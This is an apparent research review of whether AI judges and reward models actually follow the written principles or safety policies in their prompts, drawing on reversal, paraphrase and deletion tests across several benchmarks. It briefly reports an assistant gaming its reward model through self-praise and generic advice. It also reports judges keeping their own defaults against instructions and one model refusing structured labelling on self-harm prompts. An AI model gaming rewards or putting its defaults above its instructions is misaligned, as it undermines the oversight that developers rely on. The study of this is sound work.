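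A model that reads the principles correctly can reduce its penalty to zero. A model that ignores them can do the same if every principle requires A. If 15% of the principles require B, the penalty for ignoring them is at least 0.42, and if the split is even, it is at least 0.69, the same as for guessing. The incentive to use the text therefore comes from pairs on which the principles require different labels.

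### Giving the principles to the preference model

In the early version of Constitutional AI, the preference model had no such incentive because its input contained no principle. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, added the principles to that input. They called the result an instructable reward model, "reward model" being another name for a preference model. Their method had five steps:

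1. A language model wrote two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts.
2. The same model acted as the judge. For each principle, software recorded how strongly it favoured one response over the other, averaged over both response orders.
3. The researchers wrote a negative version of every principle.
4. For each prompt, software drew several principles at random and replaced some of them with their negatives.
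5. The principle with the largest gap between the two responses decided the label, and the reward model trained on the prompt, the responses, the drawn principles and that label.

Suppose the conciseness principle favours A by 0.4 and the ethics principle favours B by 1.5. The ethics principle has the larger gap, so the label is B. If the software negates the ethics principle, the label is A. The responses are identical in both cases, so the reward model can get both labels right only by using the principles' text.

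Some of the negative principles, however, were not true opposites of the positive ones. The positive principle about conciseness required an answer that conveyed the necessary information succinctly, while its negative required a response that avoided the question. A direct but long-winded answer would satisfy neither.

The labels also still depended on the original judge. If that judge preferred A under every principle, the reward model would learn to choose A under positive principles and B under negative ones. The reward model could then pass a reversal test by using only whether a principle was negative. Swapping one positive principle for another would expose the problem. Someone also had to add the rule that the largest gap decides, much like the missing priorities discussed earlier.

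Sun and colleagues found that they could change the reward model's preferences without retraining it. Their assistant had learned to raise its scores by praising its own answers, giving general advice in place of solutions, and adding unnecessary teaching examples. They added a principle against each habit to the reward model's input and described the effect as marked. But they tested the finished assistant mainly on general benchmarks, and Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardAnything* that Sun and colleagues did not systematically test how well the reward model handled new principles.

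### Training on many principles

Yu and colleagues tried to fill that gap. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training, and kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench. For each combination of a principle and a prompt, various language models wrote responses meant to follow the principle. Four large models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored and ranked the responses. The researchers then used software to find the longest ordering that at least three of the four models supported. For RABench, two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted. No one checked the roughly 4,000 training examples.

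The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to read a principle and a set of responses, reason in writing, and give scores and a ranking. The model made 20 attempts at each example. Software compared the attempts with the consensus, penalising a mistake more heavily when the responses were far apart in quality. Training then made the better attempts more likely. The table shows how often different versions ordered a pair of RABench responses correctly.

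| Version | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| RewardAnything, the full method | 81.9% |
| Without written reasoning when judging | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Trained to copy the consensus answers | 62.3% |

The full method gained more than ten points on principles that were not in its training data. Copying the consensus answers made the model worse than before training, so labels that depend on principles are evidently not enough on their own. Yu and colleagues suspect that copying led the model to memorise its training examples.

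The version without principles still scored 67.4%, against 50% for guessing. An ordinary reward model with one fixed set of preferences scored 71.4%, about the same as the untrained Qwen3-8B with the principle in its prompt. Judges without the principle probably score this well because every response came from a model told to follow it, so the more capable models wrote responses that were both better in general and closer to the principle. If we treat the 67.4% as agreement pairs and the rest as conflict pairs, RewardAnything followed the principle on about 44% of the conflict pairs. That estimate is crude because ordinary mistakes by the version without principles inflate the share of conflict pairs.

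Because each principle came with new responses, the training set also did not include the same pair under opposing principles. One smaller experiment did reuse the same answers. It paired correct, concise answers with incorrect, detailed ones and varied how the principle prioritized length and accuracy. RewardAnything chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when told to consider only accuracy, and noticeably less often when told to treat length and accuracy equally. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to unclear priorities. But the equal-priority principle also described short responses as the worst, so some of these apparent errors may have been fair readings of the text.

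### Relabelling the same content under edited rules

The training data closest to the ideal come from content classification. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Ant Group to decide whether text and images violate whatever policy is in its prompt. They took content with a known label, widened or narrowed the relevant rule or added an exemption, and then worked out the label again. For example, a photograph of a rifle in a museum might violate a rule against images of weapons but not a version that exempts museum exhibits. They also varied the wording, order and titles of the rules so that the model could not rely on these. They used other models to write entirely new rules and to check that each one fitted the content and the new label.

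SingGuard can give a verdict at once, or it can give a provisional verdict, check the rules one at a time, and then give a final one. The SingGuard team warn that after ordinary training this reasoning may only justify the provisional verdict. In the later reinforcement learning, they rewarded the final answer and excluded the first word of the output from the update, to let the reasoning overturn a verdict that came from the model's defaults.

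They tested the model on content whose label either stayed the same or changed under the new policy. The table shows the share of content that each model called unsafe, calculated from the reported accuracy figures by assuming every wrong answer was the opposite verdict. The SingGuard figures are for the mode that reasons through the rules.

| Original label | Does a rule in the new policy cover the content? | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
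|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Yes | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Unsafe | No | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Safe | Yes | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe | No | 5.6% | 8.4% |

A model that ignored the policy would label about the same share of content unsafe whether or not a rule covered it. For originally unsafe content, the two shares differed by 26 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, and by 48 for SingGuard. For originally safe content, they differed by 32 and 49 points, respectively. SingGuard was also somewhat stricter overall, but strictness alone would not have widened these differences.

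SingGuard still missed 43% of the content that was safe until a new rule prohibited it. DynaGuard, another specialised guardrail, has also performed poorly on individual policy clauses. Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general model that reasons before answering, averaged 70.9% accuracy without this training, compared with 74.2% for SingGuard and 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Better general models may therefore provide much of the same improvement.

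### A high score without reading the principle

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments for both training and testing, whereas the tests so far used labels that came largely from other models. DeepSeek-V3 turned people's written comments on individual responses into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "includes inline comments: no". The researchers kept a principle only if the other people who had commented on that response raised a similar point. This left about 33,000 examples and 1,414 different principles.

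Their model reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle. The score is $\ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$. One response can satisfy one principle and fail another, so this training can also penalise a model for ignoring the text. But the incentive to use the text may have been modest, because the filtering left an average of only 1.27 principles per comment.

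To test the model, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs of responses. Each pair comes with one of seven principles: clarity, accuracy, relevance, lack of repetition, use of the right language, inclusion of essential information, and meeting the requirements of the prompt. Three people all had to agree that one response satisfied the principle and the other did not. Judges that compare responses directly had to choose correctly with the responses shown in both orders, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time.

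| Model | Sees the principle? | Score on PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' scoring model | Yes | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | No | 89.7% |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data | No | 89.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' reasoning model | Yes | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything | Yes | 73.5% |

The labels are good, but the benchmark contains almost no conflict pairs. All seven principles describe ordinary virtues, and a response that is unclear, repetitive or wrong is usually the worse one. The Bradley-Terry model, which cannot follow principles, could therefore score 89.5% from its general preferences. The model that was given the principle scored 91.6%, a difference of about two points, or ten pairs out of 487. A developer who looked only at the 91.6% might conclude that the model follows principles very well, because that score doesn't show how little the principle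 added.

A reversal test would fix this. If models got credit only for pairs they judged correctly under both versions of the principle, a model that never sees the principle would score zero.

RewardAnything's low score needs a separate explanation, and position bias is part of it. On JudgeBench, a test of factual and logical correctness, Wang and colleagues found that RewardAnything scored 77.1% when the correct response came first and 65.1% when it came second. They also suggest that models trained to reason give too much weight to correctness, but that does not fit RewardAnything well, since its 61.7% on accuracy was its lowest score on any of the seven principles.

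### Unfamiliar and unwelcome principles

The case for training depends on its gains extending to principles that a model has not seen, because people will write new ones. RABench provides some evidence that they do, but its 50 test principles came from the same researchers and the same five categories as the training principles, and the same four models supplied the labels for both. Similarly, language models generated both SingGuard's training rules and its test rules. PrincipleBench is an even weaker test of unfamiliar principles for Wang and colleagues' own models, because clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common themes in those models' training data.

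Another result from Wang and colleagues shows that training can make a judge react to a principle without following it. For their main JudgeBench result, they chose a principle for each type of question. When they ran the same scoring model with "accuracy of information" for every question, its overall score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, so the principle clearly affected the verdicts. But on the reasoning questions, the model scored 74.5% with the original principle, "ethical compliance", and 69.4% with "accuracy of information". It is hard to see why a judge that followed its principle would find more correct answers by checking for ethics than by checking for accuracy. On the knowledge questions, the score fell by almost four points when "accuracy" became "accuracy of information".

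Principles that conflict with a model's existing preferences are a harder test. SALMON's negated principles are the most direct attempt to train for such conflicts, though Sun and colleagues used them mainly to teach prohibitions. Yu and colleagues instructed RewardAnything to put the principle above its usual preferences, but made an explicit exception for harmful content, which it was told not to endorse. This may be a sensible safeguard, but it means the model is not meant to follow the written principle in every case.

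In one example from the RewardAnything paper, the principle called for gentle teasing and the user asked how to steal a PlayStation. One response was a serious refusal, and another began playfully and then gave practical instructions. RewardAnything scored the refusal 1 out of 5 and the playful response 2, yet ranked the refusal higher. Its reasoning treated advice on theft as contrary to the intent of the principle, although the principle did not mention crime. A developer would therefore reward a different response depending on whether they trained on the scores or the ranking.

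SingGuard's results on exemptions suggest something similar. When a new policy no longer prohibited content that was originally unsafe, SingGuard correctly called it safe 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The training was much better at teaching the model to enforce new prohibitions than to permit things it would normally block. A model might have the same difficulty with a public constitution that instructs an assistant to be less cautious.

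### Giving the judge less to decide

Developers can also redesign the labelling process to depend less on the judge. One simple way is to take a majority vote over separate principles, as described earlier. Developers then control how the principles combine, though the judge's general preference for one response can still influence every vote.

Lyu and Rahmani go further by using fixed rules and a fixed ranking to turn a language model's answers to narrow questions into a label. An automated solver confirmed that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same set of answers. The method gives no label for 476 of the 5,120 possible sets of answers because they match no rule.

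Once the answers are stored, the labels must follow any edit to the rules. In 373 of the 465 pairs that Lyu and Rahmani used for training, the label favours a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal. Swapping those two verdicts in the ranking would reverse 375 labels, these 373 and two on pairs that involve a partial answer. The software could compute the new labels without running the language model again. This gives far more control over the labels than any of the trained judges offers.

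A language model still produces the stored answers, so its defaults can affect the labels at that stage. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's answers about 200 prompts with the most common answer among six people. When asked whether a prompt requested step-by-step instructions, the model wrongly answered yes 43 times and never wrongly answered no.

Errors of this kind can reverse a label. Suppose a student asks how a historical poison affected its victims. Under the rules, a substantive answer is helpful and a refusal is unjustified. But if the model wrongly records the question as a request for instructions, the answer counts as harmful and the refusal as justified. The label then favours the refusal, even though the software has applied every rule correctly.

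Excessive caution is a possible explanation for these errors, but it doesn't easily account for the others. The model also wrongly answered yes 36 times, and wrongly answered no only once, when asked whether a prompt was framed as learning or research. Under these rules, a wrong yes to that question tends to favour answering the prompt. The model may be biased towards answering yes, or it may interpret the questions more broadly than people do.

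The prompts that the model failed to classify are a clearer sign of default behaviour. It gave no usable answers for eight of the 200, and all eight were among the 22 that the researchers had marked as harmful requests about self-harm. Instead of filling in the form, the model refused or encouraged the user to seek help. Lyu and Rahmani caution that these counts do not establish why it did so. Such a reply might be appropriate in a conversation, but here it means that the rules never apply to some of the prompts for which a safety policy matters most. Editing the rules cannot fix this, so developers would need to change the model or the questions, or have people answer the questions for those prompts.

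## What happens when the principle and the judge's default disagree

Under all of these views, a judge should give the required label on most agreement pairs, because its default is already correct there, but the views differ on conflict pairs. If the judge's own preferences decide its labels, it should usually keep its default on these pairs and follow the principle mainly where its preference was weak. If labels stay unchanged because the principle is redundant, conflict pairs should be rare in ordinary data, but the judge should follow the principle when they occur. If the principle's wording is the problem, the judge should comply wherever careful readers agree on what the principle requires, and its failures should cluster where they disagree. If judges can learn to follow the text, compliance should differ widely between judges and be highest among those trained on changing principles.

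Much of the evidence comes from reversing a principle, because this turns pairs where the principle and the judge's default agree into pairs where they conflict. Only one of the experiments below uses preference labels. The others use grading or content classification, so their rates are only a rough guide to how a judge would apply a constitution.

### A judge that fails most answers

In Bagaria and colleagues' medical grading experiment, reversing a criterion changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mark for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. This seems to strongly support the view that the judge's own preferences determine its marks.

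However, the same judge also did badly when the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed. It marked both answers correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each mark. It passed 59% of the answers written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. Some of these answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them. But a judge that is poor at distinguishing answers that meet a criterion from those that don't will also respond poorly to a change in the criterion, even if it takes full account of the wording.

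The counts from the reversal experiment suggest that little of the result came from the judge's firm opinions about particular answers. The judge passed 13.3% of Gemma's answers under one version of the criteria and 5.1% under the other. If it had assigned passes at random at those rates, 17.0% of its marks would have differed between the two versions, close to the observed 16.8%. The same calculation for LLaMA's answers gives 32.7%, against an observed 32.2%. Bagaria and colleagues counted a change in either direction as a success, so random changes counted too.

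A judge that followed the criteria would have changed its marks more often than chance, and one with a fixed opinion of each answer would have changed them less often. The totals show neither tendency, though the two could have cancelled out, but they do show a strong tendency to fail answers. An answer should pass exactly one of two truly opposite criteria, so half of all marks should be passes, but only 9% of the marks for Gemma's answers were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this judge was unreliable, and much weaker evidence that it understood the reversed criteria and overrode them.

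### Depending on a policy but missing a rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a more informative pair of tests on content classification in *LPG*. One judge was DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail model (a classifier that screens what users and AI systems write) trained to apply whatever rules are in its prompt. The others were the general model Qwen3-4B and a version of it that reasons in writing before answering. The test examples came from DynaBench, a benchmark released with DynaGuard, whose policies have 13.8 rules on average and 91 at most.

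In one test, Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy. In the other, they deleted only the rules that a piece of content violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of violations a judge finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Judge | F1 with the full policy | F1 with no policy | Verdicts that became "safe" after deletion of the violated rules |
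|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | below 6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | below 6% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | below 6% | 36% |

Without a policy, all three judges called almost everything safe, so they depended on the policy text. Yet when only the relevant rules were removed, DynaGuard-8B usually gave the same verdict.

These results are compatible if the presence of any policy affects a judge separately from the individual rules. The earlier formula for a judge's default lean needs only one more term:

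$$\ln\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = d + g + s$$

Here $d$ is the judge's lean towards "unsafe" when it has no policy, $g$ is the effect of having any list of prohibitions in the prompt, and $s$ is the effect of the rule that the content violates.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has 14 rules, including one against medical advice, and it recommends a dose of a painkiller. Let $d$ be −3, $g$ be 3.5 and $s$ be 1. The judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 82% with the full policy and 5% with no policy. If the shop deletes only the rule about medical advice, the probability is still 62%, although nothing left in the policy prohibits the reply. The other 13 rules still prompt the judge to check for violations, and a drug dose resembles what policies often prohibit.

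Similarly, deleting an entire constitution might change many labels even if editing any one principle changed very few. A developer who tested only the full deletion could easily conclude that every principle was having an effect.

Some of the apparent failures may have been reasonable. A remaining rule against "risky recommendations", for example, could still cover the painkiller. But all three judges received the same kind of policies, so overlap between rules does not easily explain why the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B reached 82% and DynaGuard-8B only 36%.

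The 64% flip rate for ordinary Qwen3-4B is less reliable. The model's accuracy and F1 score together imply that it correctly flagged violations in only about 7% of the test set, compared with 21% for the reasoning version and 18% for DynaGuard-8B. The flip rate therefore either is based on few cases or includes content that the model had never classified as unsafe.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules on a different benchmark. Shuffling should not affect any verdict, but DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B lost about three points, and its reasoning version lost nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that training DynaGuard to apply policies had eroded its ability to read them. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because they compared DynaGuard with a smaller model rather than the model it was trained from.

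A smaller version, DynaGuard-4B, fell from 71.8% to 59.5% accuracy on DynaBench after Li and colleagues shuffled some of the policies and deleted violated rules from others. DynaGuard's training data came from the same benchmark, so it may simply have learned to recognise familiar combinations of rules and content. Training on written policies was evidently not enough to fix the problem here. But when Li and colleagues trained their own model on lists of rules that almost never repeated, the same changes lowered its accuracy by less than two points.

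### The same image under two policies

Both tests above depend on someone correctly identifying what a policy requires. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduced that problem by computing the labels. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 policies. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or had a medical purpose, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Software then applied each policy to those facts. For instance, a medical site's policy might allow an anatomy lesson containing nudity, while a family site's policy would block it.

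Their main measure, the Policy Shift Score, works much like the directed flip rate. It uses pairs of cases with the same image but different policies, which require different verdicts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gets both verdicts right, averaged so that each combination of image and risk category counts equally. A judge that ignores the policy scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 25%.

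| Judge | Accuracy on single cases | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with reasoning | 67.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model, had an F1 score of 59.2%, better than GPT-5.4's 57.8%, but it almost never got both verdicts right. An ordinary score like F1 can be misleading because a judge can do respectably on it without using the policy at all. If half of the cases were violations, a judge that called every image a violation would have an F1 score of about 67%.

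The failures of the stronger models may have a different cause. If a judge's mistakes on the two sides of a pair were unrelated, its Policy Shift Score would be close to its accuracy squared. For GPT-5.4, this estimate is 46%, almost exactly its actual score, so its failures look like ordinary mistakes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimate is 33%, well above its actual score of 18.8%, which suggests that it often gave the same verdict under both policies. This is only a rough check, because the two measures weight the cases differently.

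Some of those mistakes probably happened because the judge missed something in the image. A judge that overlooks a small weapon will allow the image under both policies, however well it applies them. Song and colleagues found that many models did better on conspicuous risks such as nudity and violence than on private information or regulated goods, which fits this explanation. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels were right 89% of the time, so the task was difficult but feasible.

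The best evidence in these results that training helps comes from PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B partly on matched pairs of policies for the same image. On 12 policies held out of training, the Policy Shift Score rose from 0% to 70.4%. The original model almost never changed its verdict when those policies changed, while the trained model usually changed it correctly. The held-out policies came from the same researchers and had the same structure, so this does not test rules that members of the public might write.

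### Judges that give up their defaults

The flipped-label test by Findeis and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to constitutional preference labelling. Its constitutions came from reversed human labels. The default judges usually agreed with the original labels, so most of the test pairs were conflict pairs. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

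| Judge | Agreement with reversed labels by default | Agreement when given a reversed constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

The two OpenAI rows are averages over six constitutions, while the Claude models used only the constitution that had worked best for GPT-4o on the training data.

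Even a judge that followed a short constitution perfectly would miss many labels, because the constitution captures only part of why people chose one response over another. GPT-4o's 66.4% should therefore be compared with the 68.5% it matched with ordinary constitutions and ordinary labels, rather than with 100%. The two figures are close, so GPT-4o applied principles that opposed its defaults about as well as principles that agreed with them.

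GPT-3.5-Turbo barely changed its choices on these pairs. But on 30 artificial pairs in which the required response was false, useless or rude, its agreement with the required choices rose from 0% by default to 84.4% with a constitution. Findeis and colleagues derived and tested these constitutions on the same 30 pairs, which somewhat inflates the result. Still, the judge could go against a very strong default when the responses differed blatantly on the quality that the principle named. How much a principle shifts the choices seems to depend on both the judge and how obvious that difference is.

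A judge may agree with reversed labels at a high rate without applying each principle. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few reversed principles may be enough to give a model an "opposite persona", so that it chooses the worse response even where no principle applies. GPT-4o could have matched many reversed labels this way, by responding to the overall character of the text as DynaGuard did.

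In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five judges records of what AI agents had done and asked whether each record was safe under a written policy. They then replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, the lenient version might prohibit only "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation".

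| Judge | Verdicts changed, out of 200 | Changed from unsafe to safe | Changed on an identical rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 141 | 141 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 123 | 122 | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 118 | 118 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 70 | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 64 | 0.7% |

These results would be hard to explain if judges generally ignored the text. A judge's default can match only one of two opposite verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large frontier model in the group, must therefore have departed from its default under one of the policies in all but a few of the 118 cases, and random variation could explain those few.

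The direction of the changes is weaker evidence that the judge followed the new policy's wording. If a judge became more lenient overall, almost all of its changed verdicts would go from unsafe to safe, even if it had picked up only the policy's general tone. The unchanged verdicts may be correct, because many actions are plainly safe or unsafe under either version.

Human labels give a rough idea of how many verdicts should have changed. Weng and colleagues worked from a pool of 300 records, half of which had different human labels under strict and lenient standards. If the 200 records kept that balance, a judge that agreed with people would have changed about 100 verdicts. By this estimate, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed too few verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many. A flip rate alone does not show whether a judge changed its verdicts as much as the policy required.

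A newer model, GPT-6.1-sol, also seems to have dropped a default when a rule required it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, it often named a winner when the prompt left trade-offs open, but never when an explicit rule prohibited it. Recent frontier judges therefore appear able to depart from their defaults when the instruction is clear. There is less evidence that they do so reliably when the instruction is a single principle in a long list.

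### Other reasons for a failed reversal

A judge may keep its label after a reversal because it misread a negative instruction. "Do not choose the less preachy response" is harder to follow than "choose the preachier response", though both require the same label. Bagaria and colleagues found that words such as "not" and "fail" appeared more often in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. If reversing a criterion often added such words, this could have made the judge more likely to mark the reversed criterion as unmet after already marking the original as unmet.

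That evidence is only a correlation. A criterion such as "fails to advise seeing a doctor" describes a fault, so a good judge should mark it as unmet for any answer that gives the advice. To measure the effect of negation, researchers would have to word the same reversal with and without a negation. Findeis and colleagues avoided the problem by starting their principles with "Select the response that", even when a principle asked for something bad.

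Judges can also have trouble with an unfamiliar answer format. When Kim and colleagues reversed only the numbering of a grading scale, agreement fell by more than ordinary inconsistency could explain in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. For gpt-4o-mini grading summaries, the loss beyond ordinary inconsistency was about 25 percentage points, although the description of an excellent summary had not changed. For gpt-5.4, it was about four points or less on four of the five benchmarks. The problem should matter little for preference labels, because neither A nor B conventionally means "better", but it is a good reason to reverse only the principle and keep the answer format unchanged.

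Faulty reversals are a serious concern for the medical grading study because a small language model wrote them. They are much less of a concern for PolicyShiftBench, where software computed the labels, although it relied on facts from vision models. In a human audit, 95% of the sampled cases met the benchmark's quality standard, so faulty labels cannot explain scores as low as 3% or 19%.

Safety training might make a judge refuse to apply a reversed principle that favours harm. The results from Weng and colleagues count against a broad version of this explanation, since all five judges readily became more permissive under a lenient policy. However, that policy still prohibited clear violations, so a judge could accept it and still refuse to prefer instructions for making a weapon over a refusal. SingGuard, the content classifier described earlier, became better at enforcing new prohibitions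 but no better at applying new exemptions, so caution may still have some effect.

In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges graded answers to factual questions against a reference answer in the prompt. They often failed to apply a replacement reference that contradicted their beliefs, but when the replacement matched their beliefs, they graded almost as accurately as with the original. The procedure was the same in both cases, so an inability to follow instructions is an unlikely cause. The study attributes the failures to judges putting their own knowledge ahead of the reference.

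This is some of the clearest evidence that conflict with a judge's default can itself cause the judge to neglect its instructions, but the evidence concerns disagreements about facts. A judge that disregards a false reference answer may be acting sensibly, even though it breaks its instructions. It has less reason to disregard a principle that favors shorter or more formal responses, because such a principle is not false.

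### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each experiment so far leaves out something important. Weng and colleagues did not measure the judge's default without a policy, Li and colleagues tested only small models, and PolicyShiftBench does not separate the ability to read a policy from the ability to see an image. Findeis and colleagues used real preference pairs but derived their principles from labels, so nobody knows which label each principle required on each pair.

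A better experiment could use 20 principles from a real constitution, with 30 pairs of responses for each. Several people would first decide, without seeing any of the judge's labels, which response each principle and its reversal favour. They would set aside the pairs on which they disagree and analyse them separately. Judges would then answer six prompts about every pair:

1. Which response is better, with no principle.
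2. The same question with an irrelevant principle.
3. Which response to choose under the original principle.
4. Which to choose under a reversal in positive wording.
5. Which to choose under a reversal that uses a negation.
6. Which response has more of the quality that the principle names, such as preachiness, with no request to prefer either.

Running both response orders three times each brings the total to 36 calls per pair, or 21,600 for each judge. These calls cost a small fraction of what a developer spends on labelling. Writing 600 pairs by hand would take several days, by Gardner and colleagues' estimate for similar work.

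The judges should include current frontier models, a model that has only been pretrained, and at least one model both before and after training on changing principles. Some principles should appear alone and inside the full constitution, to test whether a judge that follows a principle presented alone still follows it in a long list.

The first prompt measures how strongly the judge's default opposes the principle on each pair. Call that strength $d$, and let $s$ be the shift that the principle produces. The probability that the judge complies is then

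$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - d)}}$$

If $s$ is 2, compliance falls from 73% when $d$ is 1 to 27% when $d$ is 3. A fall this steep would support the view that the judge's own preferences decide the outcome. If $s$ is 6, compliance on the same pairs is 99% and 95%. People who consider low sensitivity harmless would need to find rates this high. If failures occurred mainly on the pairs that human readers had set aside, the principle's wording would be the more likely cause. Training would have to raise $s$ on principles the model had not seen before, especially where $d$ is large.

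The sixth prompt shows whether a judge fails because it misinterprets the principle. If it cannot identify the preachier of two refusals, it cannot follow a principle about preachiness, and a better model or a clearer definition might help. If it correctly identifies B as preachier but still picks A under both wordings of an instruction to choose the preachier response, it can interpret the principle but does not apply it.

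## Whether judges respond to meaning or only to wording

A judge's labels can change often when its principles are edited, even if it does not follow them. Suppose researchers take 50 pairs of responses and test a reversal and a paraphrase of the principle. The reversal should flip the label on every pair, and the paraphrase should change none. One judge changes 40 labels after the reversal and none after the paraphrase, while another changes 20 after each. Both judges change 40 labels in 100 trials, but only the first judge's labels show any sign of depending on what the edits mean.

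| | The label changes | The label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes which response should win | Correct | Insensitive to meaning |
| The edit changes only the wording | Oversensitive to wording | Correct |

A judge that ignores its principles always passes the bottom row. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge that changes its verdict after any edit always passes the top row. Averaging the rows would give both judges 50%, so researchers need to report them separately.

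If the judge's own preferences determine its labels, neither paraphrasing a principle nor changing its meaning should change many of them. If the principle is too vague to determine which response is better, paraphrases should change labels mainly on pairs where human readers also disagree.

### Rewording a criterion without changing its meaning

Rewording alone changes some labels. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another asked whether it was "accurate". They also repeated an instruction unchanged to measure each judge's ordinary inconsistency, and subtracted that from the effect of rewording.

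When Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the instruction given to judges, agreement fell by 18.1 percentage points for rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It fell by 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Choosing between responses is the closest of these tasks to preference labelling, and judges varied a lot on it, with Gemini 3.7 Flash losing 1.9 points and Llama 4 Scout losing 13.1. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, the researchers could not show that the average loss on this task was larger than two points, the smallest effect they considered important. They also reworded the whole instruction rather than a principle, and nobody outside the project checked that the two versions meant the same thing.

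Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much larger effect. They gave five judges five wordings of each evaluation prompt and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings in the main results, or 0.24 according to the accompanying text. Ten human annotators using the same wordings reached 0.80, so the rewordings were probably not confusing.

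The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Many of the tasks in *Prompt Lottery* used five- or ten-point rating scales, where a judge that moves from 7 to 8 counts as inconsistent even though the change may not affect which response wins. JudgeSense also found its largest effect on a rating task. Most of the judges in *Prompt Lottery* were older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and people rated its paraphrases only 76 out of 100 for equivalence. The smaller JudgeSense figure is therefore a better guide to preference labels, though still a rough one.

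Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, changed only the grammar of the criteria. They wrote 12 criteria for judging emotional support conversations, each in Korean and English and in four forms: a plain requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a conditional rule, and a rule with an exception equivalent to that condition. On short conversations written for the test, six low-cost models gave different verdicts under equivalent wordings in 2.8% to 10.1% of cases in English and 3.8% to 24.3% in Korean. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in at most 3.5% of cases in either language.

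This supports the earlier suggestion that negation could explain some failed reversals. In one case, the criterion required the counsellor not to finish the conversation without summarising it. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised it, but then returned the verdict "violated". It did not make this error when the same requirement was worded positively.

Han and Kim did not subtract how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, so their figures include some ordinary inconsistency. Claude wrote the criteria and the test conversations, and no person reviewed them before the experiment, so some pairs of wordings may not mean exactly the same thing. Opus 5.5's low rate is encouraging, but it may be partly due to the model being allowed to reason before answering and to 9.5% of its verdicts being missing.

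Kim and colleagues gave seven judges reversed grading scales, another change that should make no difference. In 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement fell by more than two percentage points beyond what ordinary inconsistency would explain. On a ten-point scale, this loss ranged from 6.7 to 33.3 percentage points, and even gpt-5.4 lost 15.5.

The effect also depended on the criterion. For summaries, six of the seven judges were most affected when grading coherence or relevance, and least affected when checking whether the summary was consistent with its source. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are less affected when they can check a criterion against something other than their own sense of quality. They offer this only as a hypothesis because other results did not fit it. For example, safety was among the most affected abilities on another benchmark, even though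 its criteria were fairly explicit.
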